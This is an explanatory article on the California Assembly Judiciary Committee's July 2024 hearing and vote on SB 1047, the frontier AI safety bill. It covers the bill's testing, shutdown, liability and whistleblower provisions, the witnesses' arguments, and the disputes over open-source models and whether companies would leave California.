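# The California Assembly Judiciary Committee's hearing and vote on SB 1047, July 2024

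## The bill, the committee and the witnesses

On 2 July 2024 the Judiciary Committee of the California State Assembly heard Senate Bill 1047, a proposal by Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco to make companies test the largest artificial intelligence models for catastrophic risks. The committee passed it by 9 votes to 1, with two members not voting.

The bill's full name was the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. "Frontier" was the industry's word for the most capable general-purpose models of the day. American states had only begun to legislate on AI. Colorado had just enacted SB 205, a consumer protection law that many regard as the country's first comprehensive AI statute, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024). Wiener's bill was narrower, targeting models larger than any then known to exist and harms on the scale of mass casualties.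 To become law, it had to pass committee and floor votes in both the Senate and the Assembly and then get the governor's signature, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

### What the bill required

The committee worked from the 20 June version of the bill, the seventh revision since February according to the amendment dates in LegiScan's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing two weeks earlier, sets out the substance of that version.

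A developer first had to decide whether its model was a "covered model". Until 2027, that meant one whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices, as the developer reasonably assessed them. The most advanced models of mid-2024 had used roughly a tenth of that computing power. A company could also create a new covered model by fine-tuning an existing one (training it further on new data) if the extra training took at least 3 × 10^25 operations.

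Below that second threshold, the original developer stayed responsible for copies of its model, including those other people had modified, which the bill called derivatives. The committee's staff doubted that any developer could bear this responsibility. According to leaked and possibly unreliable figures, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, the small units of text that a model reads. OpenAI's guidance to customers indicated that fine-tuning begins to change a model's behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, or about 200,000 tokens. The first number is some 65 million times the second, so someone else could alter a model considerably while staying far below the threshold at which they would become responsible for it. The bill addressed this by letting a new state office revise both computing thresholds from 2027, but only the Legislature could change the $100 million floor, apart from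 adjustments for inflation.

Everything else turned on the phrase "critical harm", which covered four things:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, with mass casualties
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage
- the same level of harm from a model acting autonomously in a way that would be a serious or violent felony in a human
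- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

Harm from information that was publicly accessible anyway did not count.

Before training a covered model, the developer had to write a safety and security protocol and send a copy to the state. The protocol had to give "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill defined reasonable assurance only as something short of full or practical certainty. The protocol also had to specify tests and acceptable results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests, and explain how the testing accounted for later modification of the model. The developer had to put senior staff in charge of compliance, secure the model against theft and misuse, and review the protocol every year.

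Before using the model or offering it to the public, the developer had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing a critical harm, and then put reasonable safeguards in place. The developer also had to ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that people could trace the model's actions back to the model. If an unreasonable risk remained, the bill prohibited commercial or public use of the model.

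Under the bill, developers had to have a way to shut a model down in place before they first began training it. A "full shutdown" meant stopping the training, the model and every derivative under the developer's control. The definition did not cover copies that other people had downloaded.

The developer would have to certify compliance under penalty of perjury, within 30 days of first release and every year after that while the model stayed in use. The chief technology officer or someone more senior would have to sign the annual certificate. From 2028 the developer would also need a certificate from an outside auditor. The developer would have to report safety incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), to the state within 72 hours.

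The bill also set requirements for businesses other than developers. Operators of large computing clusters, chiefly cloud providers, had to find out the identity, means of payment and business purpose of any customer renting enough capacity to train a covered model, and whether the customer meant to train one. They had to keep these records for seven years and be able to shut down the machines. The definition included clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations a second, enough to perform 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days. Cluster operators and developers selling access to covered models also had to publish uniform price schedules, though cluster operators could give discounts to universities, public bodies and noncommercial researchers.

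To help smaller players, the bill also directed California's Department of Technology to commission consultants to create CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster for research into safe AI and for people who could not afford such computing power. It created the Frontier Model Division, a state office that would review developers' certificates, accredit auditors, issue guidance, publish anonymised incident reports and charge fees to cover its costs. A five-member Board of Frontier Models would supervise the Division. The governor would choose three members, one each from the open-source community, the AI industry and academia, and each house of the Legislature would choose one. The Attorney General would enforce the bill in court.

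### The route to the Judiciary Committee

Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024, with Senators Roth, Rubio and Stern as coauthors, after publishing a detailed outline the previous September. Open States' *Vote on SB 1047* (2024) records that the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it by 9 votes to 0 on 2 April, with neither of the committee's two Republicans voting. The full Senate passed it by 32 to 1 on 21 May, according to Tech Policy Press. In the Assembly it went first to the Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which approved it by 8 votes to 0 on 18 June. The Open States roll call for that day shows that the committee's three Republicans, Diane Dixon, Josh Hoover and Joe Patterson, did not vote.

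The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had rewritten much of the bill. Its largest change was to abolish the "limited duty exemption", which would have let a developer escape most of the duties by certifying that a model had no hazardous capabilities. The California Chamber of Commerce had pointed out that developers would have to make this judgment before training, when there was no model to test, and called the result a "perpetual catch-22". The committee's staff also found the arrangement confusing, but the amended bill required every developer of a covered model to do the risk assessment, which was not the remedy business wanted.

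Several other changes closed gaps in the drafting. The June text had told developers to "refrain" from releasing a dangerous model, and the staff, citing a dictionary, worried that this only required developers to try not to. The new text prohibited it outright. Under the old text, a developer might also have avoided most of the bill's requirements by copying its own model to different hardware and calling the copy a derivative. Another clause had excluded harms that would be nearly as easy to cause without the model. The staff pointed out that this might exclude a stabbing spree by a robot, because the robot's maker could have stabbed people without it. The committee replaced that clause with the narrower exception for public information. It also required outside audits from 2028, gave the Division its power over the computing thresholds, added the Board, and moved the Division out of the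 Department of Technology, where the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* had placed it in the spring.

When a Chamber of Commerce lobbyist brought up liability before the Privacy Committee on 18 June, the chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, replied that her committee was deferring to the Judiciary Committee on it "for jurisdictional purposes" (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2024). Wiener had already agreed to rework the bill's enforcement and whistleblower provisions with the Judiciary Committee.

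SB 1047 went straight from the Privacy Committee to the Judiciary Committee because the two committees review different aspects of a bill. The Privacy Committee had examined it as technology policy, while the Judiciary Committee deals with civil law, including liability, civil rights, family law, property, contracts and the courts. The Assembly Judiciary Committee's *2023–2024 Bill Summary* lists SB 1047 under damages and civil penalties, beside bills on cannabis advertising and carbon offsets. Other entries show that a liability clause can determine whether the committee hears a bill. A bill requiring bars to report suspected drink spiking, for example, was due for a hearing because one clause made bars liable for failing to comply. After that clause was removed, the committee did not hear the bill.

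The committee stopped only five of the 159 Senate bills assigned to it in 2023 and 2024. Four died there and one failed. SB 1047 had passed the Senate 32 to 1, and its author could reasonably expect it to get through the committee. He could be less sure what changes the members would want.

### The committee and its rules

Ash Kalra, who represents San Jose, chaired the committee, with Diane Dixon as vice-chair. The other ten members were Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, Isaac Bryan, Damon Connolly, Matt Haney, Brian Maienschein, Tina McKinnor, Blanca Pacheco, Joe Patterson, Eloise Gómez Reyes and Kate Sanchez. Four of the twelve (Bauer-Kahan, Bryan, Dixon and Patterson) also sat on the Privacy Committee, which had already considered the bill.

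The Assembly Judiciary Committee's *Agenda* (2024) lists 20 bills for a hearing scheduled for 8:30 a.m., two of them proposed for approval without discussion. SB 1047 was item 10, and Wiener presented it directly after his bill on pharmacy benefits. Each side could bring two main witnesses, who had about two minutes each. Everyone else could give only a name, an organisation and a position. Members came and went throughout because other committees were meeting at the same time. CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024), records Wiener apologising to the public for this.

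Two minutes is very little time for a bill this complex. One opposition witness ran out of time partway through a list of objections and asked for "one more," but Kalra answered that he had already allowed extra time. Once their time was up, witnesses could speak again only to answer a member's question.

### Who testified

Both main witnesses in favour came from the bill's sponsors. In California, a bill's sponsors are the outside groups that promote it, and its author is the legislator who carries it. SB 1047's three sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action.

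Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research institute and sister organisation of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. He is a machine learning researcher whose work includes the GELU activation function, a mathematical function used in many large AI models, and several widely used tests of what such models can do. Sunny Gandhi was vice president of political affairs at Encode Justice, a youth movement with over 1,000 members that Sneha Revanur founded in 2020 as a teenager in San Jose. Gandhi told the committee that people in the organisation had received threats over their support for the bill.

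Wiener also brought Chris Painter, policy director of METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), to answer technical questions. METR had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic on safety testing, so Painter probably had the most direct knowledge of anyone in the room about whether the bill's tests were feasible. No member asked Painter a question.

Laura Bennett, of the lobbying firm California Advisors, spoke against the bill for the California Chamber of Commerce, which had led a coalition of trade associations that wrote to the Privacy Committee. The other opposing witness, Ion Stoica, had been a professor of computer science at UC Berkeley since 2000 and led its Sky Computing Lab. His group had built some of the most widely used open-source software for AI, as well as Chatbot Arena, a popular system for ranking language models. He had also co-founded four companies, Conviva, Databricks, Anyscale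 and Opaque, and told the committee that the last three were based on open-source software from Berkeley. He therefore had both a research and a business interest in how the bill treated open models.

Six people then came to the microphone to support the bill, and eleven to oppose it. The supporters represented the service employees' union SEIU California, Consumer Watchdog, the technology policy group TechEquity, a startup called Momentum and the bill's two other sponsors. The opponents included representatives of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the industry groups TechNet, Chamber of Progress and the Computer and Communications Industry Association, several regional business councils, and Context Fund, which spoke for open-source developers. California Life Sciences opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it.

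In written positions, however, supporters had outnumbered opponents. The list that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection published in June has 39 organisations in support and 19 opposed, with two more on each side whose position depended on amendments. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that often fights technology regulation, was one of the two that would support an amended bill. Neither count is a good measure of strength, because many of the supporters were small AI safety groups and startups, while a single trade association may speak for dozens of large companies. OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic, the companies with most at stake, do not appear under their own names on the June list, and none of them sent anyone to speak on 2 July.

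## Liability, enforcement and whistleblower protection

Wiener opened by accepting amendments worked out with the Judiciary Committee. In the CalMatters transcript, he lists them as new whistleblower protections, a restructured enforcement section, and technical changes that followed from the Privacy Committee's work. BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* dates the staff analysis containing them to 1 July, so the opposition had about a day to review it. Bennett told the members that the Chamber of Commerce was still studying the liability changes but expected its objections to remain. The amended bill came out on 3 July, the day after the vote.

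### The new enforcement section

In the June version, only the Attorney General could enforce the bill in court. The July text, which LegiScan shows alongside the deleted June provisions, kept the Attorney General's power to sue and listed the unlawful acts. Developers would break the law by failing to meet any of their safety duties or by violating the whistleblower rules, and cluster operators by failing to check their customers. Either would also break it by failing to publish prices. The July text also let the Labor Commissioner, who enforces state employment law, sue over whistleblower violations that breached the Labor Code. Neither version had a private right of action, which would have let members of the public sue under the statute.

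| | 20 June version | 3 July version |
|---|---|---|
| Civil penalty | Up to 10% of the cost of training compute, then up to 30%; only for violations from 2026 | Same |
| Injunction or deletion of the model | Only after death, injury, property damage or theft, or with an imminent threat to public safety; no deletion for violations before 2026 | Same condition, but no starting date for deletion |
| Full shutdown | No harm needed for violations from 2026 | Same condition as for an injunction |
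| Damages | For "persons aggrieved", for violations from July 2025 | No starting date, and no mention of who receives them |
| Attorney's fees | No specific provision | Recoverable |
| Contracts that shift liability to users | No provision | Void |

Developers gained one protection, because a court could no longer shut down a model without harm or an imminent threat. But they lost most of their grace periods, and they could not use their terms of service to make customers pay for the developers' own violations. That last change went against the Chamber, which wanted the law to put more responsibility on the people who use models. Both versions also required courts to disregard corporate structures that a company had set up to avoid liability.

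The July text allowed punitive damages under the usual Civil Code rule, which requires clear and convincing evidence of oppression, fraud or malice. The Attorney General could also recover ordinary damages, but the text no longer referred to "persons aggrieved", so it was unclear whose losses those damages would cover.

Some of the "technical" amendments changed what counted as a critical harm. A cyberattack counted only if the model had provided precise instructions for it. For a model acting on its own, the committee widened the definition from serious or violent felonies to any crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence, so long as the model had limited human oversight. The thresholds of mass casualties or $500 million in damage did not change. A new exception excluded harm from a model combined with other software if the model had not materially contributed to that software's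 ability to cause the harm. The committee also dropped the plan for the state to accredit the outside auditors.

### What a violation could cost

The bill capped the civil penalty at 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30 percent for each later one. Three violations could therefore cost a developer up to $70 million if the computing power cost $100 million, or $700 million if it cost $1 billion. The bill did not define a single violation, so a court would have had to decide whether a protocol missing three elements counted as one violation or three.

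The calculation used average market prices at the time of training, regardless of what the developer said it had spent. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, a commentary on an earlier round of amendments, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed this as a way to avoid "Hollywood Accounting", the film industry's practice of arranging its books to show no profit.

The $10 million maximum applied to every violation, however serious. A developer that missed the ten-business-day deadline for sending the state a revised protocol could be fined as much as one that released a dangerous model, though a judge could set a lower penalty. The maximum was only 2 percent of the $500 million in damage that could make a cyberattack a critical harm. After a disaster, damages would probably have mattered much more than the penalty. Wiener's successor bill, SB 53, had a maximum of $1 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy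 and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025).

### What employees could report

Wiener had said at an earlier hearing, also transcribed by CalMatters, that the bill had protected whistleblowers from the beginning. The subject had become more prominent in June, when a group of current and former OpenAI employees released an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that AI companies had only weak obligations to share what they knew about the risks. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the letter at the start of their analysis of SB 1047.

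The June text protected employees who told the Attorney General that they had reasonable cause to believe their employer was breaking the bill's safety rules. The July text also protected reports to the Labor Commissioner. It covered reports of danger even where the employer was breaking no law, as long as the employee had reasonable cause to believe that an AI model posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling critical harm. The model could be too small for the rest of the bill to cover, but the employer still had to be a developer of a covered model or one of that developer's contractors.

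These employers could not punish an employee for such a report or use an employment contract to prevent one. "Employee" included corporate officers, and also contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on a model's hazardous capabilities. Anyone harmed by a violation could ask a court for a temporary or preliminary order, for example to block a dismissal. This was a limited exception to Wiener's statement at the hearing that only the Attorney General could file a lawsuit.

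Employers also had to provide an anonymous internal channel for complaints and tell each employee who complained, every month, what they had done in response. At least once a quarter, they had to share the complaints and responses with directors and officers who were not implicated in them. The July text extended this channel to violations of any law and to failures to tell employees about known risks, and required employers to keep the records for seven years.

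The protection covered employees who reported to the two state officials, but not those who went straight to a journalist. The officials could publish a complaint if they thought this served the public interest. Existing whistleblower law also continued to apply.

### The argument over guarantees

The dispute at the hearing was about liability, and nobody questioned the whistleblower provisions. Bennett argued that the bill required developers to "guarantee that they can prevent certain harms", with criminal and civil liability if they failed. On this reading, a company officer would have to certify under penalty of perjury that a model would not lead to certain outcomes, whatever other people did with it.

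Bennett compared the developer to a company that designs powerful engines. Under an equivalent law, the company would have to certify that nobody could use or misuse its engine to build an unreasonably dangerous car. It would then be automatically liable for any harm the car caused, even if the engine had no defect and the company had no part in building the car. Bennett said SB 1047 would upend ordinary product liability law, which generally protects the maker of a sound component in that situation.

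Wiener called the claim about guarantees "simply untrue" and said the bill did not impose strict liability, which is liability for harm regardless of fault. He said a developer had to evaluate its model, certify that it had done so, and take steps to reduce any serious risk it found. He accepted the comparison with vehicles but argued that, although someone who crashes a plane into a building is responsible for the crash, the manufacturer still has to follow safety procedures when designing the engine. Those procedures, he said, reduce risk but do not guarantee that nothing will go wrong. Wiener agreed that developers were only one part of the chain and pointed to other bills then before the Legislature that dealt with uses of AI such as deepfakes.

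Wiener had already answered his critics in a six-page letter dated 1 July. He told the committee that he welcomed opposition but wanted people to describe the bill accurately. He objected in particular to the claim that developers could go to prison because a model did something they had not anticipated. Kalra said he had read the letter, found it "very thorough", and thought it addressed many of the concerns.

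The bill's text mostly supports Wiener on whether developers had to guarantee that no harm would occur. A developer's protocol had to give only "reasonable assurance", which by definition fell short of certainty. The annual certificate had to describe the critical harms that the model might reasonably cause and assess the risk that the protocol would fail to prevent them. An officer could not sensibly provide that information and also promise that no harm would occur. The Frontier Model Division also had to propose jury instructions that covered how a developer's protocol compared with those of similar developers. This comparison would be pointless if harm alone made a developer liable.

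Even so, the bill's opponents were not the only ones who said developers had to prove their models safe. The whistleblower law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto wrote in *Proposed California AI Bill Contains Whistleblower Provisions* (2024) that developers would need to prove that their models would not enable "hazardous capabilities".

Wiener's summary left out the bill's ban on commercial or public use of a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The ban applied regardless of what the developer knew, so a company could run every test in its protocol, report the results honestly, and still break the law if a court later decided that the risk had been unreasonable. This went beyond a duty to test and take precautions, but it was not strict liability, because the Attorney General would have to show more than the harm itself.

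Bennett was also right that developers would have some responsibility for what other people did, since the safety duties extended to modified copies of their models. The new exception for combined software only partly addressed this. It would protect a developer whose model had not materially contributed to the danger of the combined software, but not one whose sound model made someone else's badly designed software dangerous.

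Wiener compared signing the certificate under penalty of perjury to signing a tax return or a driver's licence application, where a lie is a crime and a mistake is not. This is broadly right, because perjury in California requires a knowing falsehood. However, the state's Penal Code treats an unqualified statement of something the speaker does not know to be true as equivalent to a knowing falsehood. The officer had to certify compliance with every safety requirement, including the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Such compliance is much harder to know than one's own income. An officer who explained the tests and the remaining uncertainty would probably have been safe, but one who signed without checking might not have been. Wiener removed the perjury clause in August.

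### Patterson's two questions

Joe Patterson, a Republican, liked the idea of testing but thought the penalties might be "heavy handed" for something the state had not yet tried. He also worried that they might discourage investment in California. He asked whether the state could start by having companies test their models and report the results.

Wiener replied that lawsuits would be rare because only the Attorney General could bring them, and that office did not have the staff to sue everyone. He said it had filed almost no lawsuits over housing, and only in the most extreme situations. He added that a developer could be sued only if it had failed to do what the bill required and catastrophic harm had resulted. He did not defend the size of the penalties or mention the 10 and 30 percent figures. When he called his approach "light touch", Patterson answered that nobody, for or against the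 bill, had described it to him that way.

Wiener was wrong about catastrophic harm, because the Attorney General had to prove only a violation to obtain a civil penalty. In his opening statement, he had said correctly, under both the June and July texts, that the Attorney General could sue if a developer skipped the safety evaluation or violated another provision. A developer that missed the 72-hour deadline for reporting the theft of a model could have owed millions of dollars even if no one had been hurt.

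A court could order a developer to modify, shut down or delete a model only if there was harm or an imminent threat. The harm did not have to be catastrophic, and an injury to one person or damage to any property was enough. The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* lists limiting civil penalties to cases of actual harm or imminent risk as a change to the bill, which suggests that the earlier version allowed penalties without either.

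Oddly, under the July text, the Attorney General could immediately seek a penalty against a developer that refused to test its model, but apparently could not get an injunction requiring the tests until the model had caused harm or posed an imminent threat. The text also allowed "any other relief that the court deems appropriate", but a judge might have hesitated to use that phrase to get around an explicit limit.

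Patterson's other question was about tort law, which lets people sue whoever wrongfully harms them. Wiener had said several times that AI developers already faced such lawsuits. If someone used a model to burn down a building, for example, the victims could sue both that person and the developer, and a court would decide whether the developer was responsible. He described liability under the bill as far narrower. Patterson asked why, in that case, the Attorney General needed a new power.

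Wiener said the bill "defines a responsibility" by telling developers to do the testing, to reduce the risk that anyone would need to use tort law. This was a better argument than his claim that the bill was narrow. California's general negligence rule, set out in the Senate Judiciary Committee's April analysis, makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. Someone who has not been injured cannot use that rule to sue a developer for skipping a test, but the Attorney General could have sued for this under SB 1047.

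The bill was therefore narrower than tort law in who could sue and which models it covered, but broader in when a lawsuit could begin. It added to tort law, preserving all existing rights and remedies. It might also have helped private plaintiffs, although they could not sue under the bill itself. California courts can presume negligence when a defendant has broken a safety law and caused the kind of injury the law was meant to prevent. After a disaster, victims suing under tort law could have tried to use a developer's violation of SB 1047 to establish that presumption.

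## Voluntary testing, open-source models and California's industry

Most of the remaining discussion on 2 July was about predictions. Members and witnesses disagreed over whether the dangers were real enough to justify legislation, how the bill would affect models that anyone can download, and whether it would drive people out of California.

### Legislating before harm occurs

The bill's supporters relied heavily on promises that AI companies had already made. In the CalMatters transcript, Wiener says that all the large laboratories had committed to safety evaluations "over and over again", at the White House and in South Korea. Damon Connolly, a Democrat, welcomed these commitments but worried that the public had to depend on them. He asked the bill's opponents how anyone could be confident that companies would always honour such promises when the harm might be catastrophic. He also asked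 whether the opponents themselves had signed the commitments and, if not, why not.

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, promised the White House that their own staff and outside experts would test new models for biological, chemical, cyber and other risks before release. The companies also promised to protect unreleased model weights and to publish reports on their models' capabilities and limitations. They intended the commitments to last until regulations covering much the same issues came into force. In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies went further and agreed to publish safety frameworks before a summit in France the following February. Each company would decide what level of risk was intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

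The bill required more than Wiener suggested when he told the committee, "that's all we're asking folks to do". Under the Seoul commitments, a company set its own limits and judged for itself whether it had met them. Under SB 1047, an officer had to certify compliance under penalty of perjury, and the Attorney General could ask a court to decide whether a risk was unreasonable. The commitments were good evidence that companies considered testing feasible, but not that they had accepted anything like the bill's legal consequences.

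Stoica was the only opponent who answered Connolly, and he did not say who had signed. He argued that the bill used hypothetical tests to regulate hypothetical risks. He wanted the state to fund a research institute that would study how models work and develop and publish benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models). He said companies would run a credible benchmark on their own models, and a third party could run it if they refused. Public, marketing and peer pressure would then push companies to do well. Legislators could make testing mandatory later if they understood the risks and the tests, and if companies still did not act.

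Stoica knew from Chatbot Arena how eagerly companies compete on a public ranking. That ranking measures how much people like a model's answers, so a high position helps a company sell its model. Most customers have much less reason to care how a model scores on a test of weapons knowledge. SB 1047 also required an assessment before a model's release, when outsiders usually cannot test it.

Calling the tests "hypothetical" went too far, because at least one existed. Hendrycks had mentioned the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which he created with the company Scale AI. Its multiple-choice questions measure what a model knows, and a high score does not establish that the model could help someone build a weapon. The field was still immature. In *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), a letter sent to Wiener a month after the hearing, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz complained that there were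 no standard measures of AI safety for auditors or companies to use. The bill dealt with this by letting each developer choose its own tests, which left room for better ones but also left developers unsure what a court would accept.

Hendrycks answered Connolly by pointing to companies that had cut back their safety staff. He said Meta had disbanded its responsible AI team and released the news on a Friday evening so that nobody would notice. He said Microsoft had also disbanded one of its teams, and that safety researchers had been leaving OpenAI. In his 1 July letter to the startup incubator Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) had argued that commitments "may shift and change" as companies get new leaders and face new competition. Hendrycks's examples supported that argument, but they did not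 prove that a company had broken a commitment, since a company can close a team and give its work to others.

Later evidence on the White House commitments is mixed. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the 16 eventual signatories on their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, but the average was a little over half. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on protecting model weights. Some of them may have had good undisclosed security, but the public had no way to check, which was Connolly's concern.

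Stoica also compared AI to cars, saying that "we didn't regulate in 1900". Connolly asked whether the state should wait for a catastrophe. Wiener said people could debate whether 1900, 1910 or 1940 would have been the right time to regulate cars, but that a massive number of people had died by the time regulation came in the 1960s. Congress passed the first major federal law on car safety standards in 1966, when about 50,000 Americans a year were dying on the roads. States had started regulating drivers much earlier, and Connecticut set a speed limit for cars in 1901. The early history of cars is therefore a better precedent for focusing the law on users, as the Chamber of Commerce favored, than for having no law at all.

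Cars also differ from AI in a way that weakens Stoica's argument. Car deaths mostly happen a few at a time, so regulators can learn from early crashes before the total grows very large. SB 1047 was about events that might kill many people the first time they happened. If such events were possible, waiting for evidence of harm could mean acting only after many people had died. But this difference does not show that such events were likely, or that the bill's tests would have prevented them.

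Stoica's last objection was that the bill tried to make models safer by limiting their cost and computing power, although safer cars and planes cost more to build. He said developers would have to choose between a capable open-source model and a weaker one that might be safer. The bill used cost and computing power to decide which models it covered but did not limit either, so a developer could build a model of any size if it met the safety duties. A developer that wanted to avoid those duties would still have had a reason to stay just below the thresholds.

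### Open-source models

About a week before Wiener's letter, Andreessen Horowitz published an open letter arguing that the bill would "stifle open-source AI", as Fortune (2024) reported. The dispute had begun with the bill's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down. CalChamber (2024), the California Chamber of Commerce's advocacy site, had objected in April that this requirement, together with liability for how other people used a model, would make it harder for developers to release open models.

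A company can turn off a model that it offers only through its own website or servers. If it publishes the weights, other people can download them and run the model on their own machines, without the company's servers, and the company may not know who has a copy. The company could try to build in a remote off switch, but people who control the files and the software that runs them could try to remove it. Andreessen Horowitz added that hackers might use such a switch.

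The 5 June version of the bill tried to exclude open models by referring to licences that the licensor had not granted "on a discretionary basis". The Chamber called this exclusion unnecessarily difficult to interpret, and the Privacy Committee replaced it on 20 June. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) explained that a developer could now build the shutdown capability into the hardware that trained or ran a model, rather than into the model itself. The duty would cover a derivative only if the developer controlled it. The committee's staff wrote that open-source developers could "rest easy" because the models they downloaded would not contain a permanent kill switch.

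Andreessen Horowitz argued that developers still had to be able to shut down every covered model, wherever it was. The new definition listed "a covered model" and, separately, derivatives "controlled by a developer", so the firm read the control limit as applying only to derivatives. This was a fair criticism of the drafting, but probably not the best reading of it. The bill counted even an unmodified copy of a covered model as a derivative, so a downloaded copy was a derivative outside the developer's control. Wiener settled the matter in August by extending the control limit to covered models.

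Under the bill, some downloaded copies of open models could still be shut down, because cloud providers had to be able to shut down a large customer's machines even when the customer was using them to run someone else's open model. This requirement did not cover copies running on machines the user owned.

Kalra asked Wiener about liability once a model became open source. Wiener repeated that tort law already applied, and said that Meta, which was the largest open-source developer as far as he knew, had publicly committed to testing. He added that the original developer was no longer responsible once someone had fine-tuned the model past a certain threshold, because it "effectively becomes a new model".

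That threshold had also changed in June. Previously, a modified model stopped being a derivative only if its fine-tuning took more than 25 percent of the computing power used in the original training. The new threshold was a fixed 3 × 10^25 operations. For an original model trained with 10^26 operations, the difference was small, since 25 percent of that is 2.5 × 10^25. For one trained with 10^27 operations, the old rule would have kept the original developer responsible until someone fine-tuned it with 2.5 × 10^26 operations, more than eight times the new figure. The change therefore helped the developers of the largest models most. It did little about modifications that required far less computing power, which were the committee staff's concern.

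The bill defined a developer as someone who trained a covered model or fine-tuned one past the threshold, so a startup making small changes to a downloaded model would not have counted as one. Andreessen Horowitz wrongly claimed that the law would apply to anyone who modified a covered model in any way. The firm was right, however, that the July text set no minimum cost for fine-tuning, a gap that Wiener also closed in August.

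Even without a shutdown duty, the bill would have been harder on open models than on closed ones. Before release, a developer would have had to consider what other people might do to its model, including removing its safeguards. A company with a closed model can monitor users, block dangerous requests and fix problems later, but it cannot recall weights once it has published them. Two equally capable models could therefore pose different risks, and the bill might have let a company sell access to one through its servers but not publish the other. Wiener was right that the bill did not ban open-source releases, but it could have prevented the release of a particular open model that was dangerous and easy to modify, which supporters would say was its purpose.

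The open-source provisions that Wiener listed in his letter would not have changed this. They included the open-source seat on the Board of Frontier Models and an advisory committee on open-source AI, but the committee would have written testing guidelines for open models that could not cause critical harm and advised on tax credits for those too small for the bill to cover. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024), three organisations that build or distribute open-source software and models, told Wiener in August that they supported his goals but thought the bill needed significant improvement to avoid harming the open-source community.

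No open model was large enough for the bill to cover in July 2024, but Meta released one that came close, Llama 3.1 405B, three weeks after the hearing. According to figures that Andreessen Horowitz cited from the research group Epoch AI, the model had taken more than 3 × 10^25 operations to train, and training compute was growing by an estimated 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a developer starting from 3 × 10^25 operations would reach the bill's compute threshold of 10^26 in about ten months.

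Stoica predicted that if the bill passed, "within one year we will all use open source models developed overseas", probably in China, because the law would discourage Californians and other Americans from building them. He said three of the top six open-source models on Chatbot Arena were already Chinese.

Although the bill did not become law, Chinese developers went on to release many of the leading open-weight models. The best known is DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, whose weights the company released in January 2025, less than four months after the veto.

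This shows that Chinese open models could reach the front rank without SB 1047. It does not prove Stoica's forecast wrong, since he was predicting what would happen if the bill passed, and he was right that Chinese developers were catching up. If the bill had passed and the same thing had happened, many people would probably have blamed the bill, and they would have been at least partly mistaken, though the law might still have made the American position worse. Having the leading models also does not mean having all the users, and American companies were still competing. OpenAI, for example, released its gpt-oss open-weight models in August 2025.

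### Whether companies and researchers would leave

Stoica also predicted that California would lose its competitive edge in AI. He said researchers in a fast-growing field do not want "arbitrary limitations" and go where they can do their best work. He predicted that more doctoral students of Chinese origin would return to China, and that others might go to Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates, which offered huge research funding. He said this was already happening.

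If researchers were already leaving, however, SB 1047 was not the original cause, and rejecting the bill would not increase California's research funding. Few university researchers could spend $100 million on training a model, so the bill would have affected most of them indirectly, by changing which models they could download and study, though that could still matter. House Science Committee Democrats warned in a letter to Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas that the bill would encourage companies to develop models privately. They also worried that much of California's open-source work would move elsewhere.

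Patterson used Stoica as an example of what California could lose. He asked where Stoica had come from and learned that Stoica had earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh before moving to Berkeley. Patterson said that California was attracting people with research and technology that were "unique globally", and that he knew Wiener did not intend to spoil that. But he worried that the penalties might drive investment away.

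Wiener replied that leaving California would not exempt a company from the bill, which applied to any developer doing business in the state, even one that built its model in Miami. The bill did not require a licence or permission to train or release a model, ideas that he said he had rejected. In his opening statement, he had recalled similar warnings about California's data privacy law, which he said had not driven companies out.

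Y Combinator had argued that companies outside California would be free of the bill's burden, creating "a massive incentive" to move. In his letter, Wiener called this inaccurate and said that the bill worked like the state's privacy laws. But Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that the bill did not require a developer to do business in California or have any other connection with the state. The firm was right about the wording, because the bill defined a developer by what it trained and did not mention where. Even the final text in the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024) contains no such requirement, whereas the privacy law that Wiener used as his model expressly applies to companies that do business in California.

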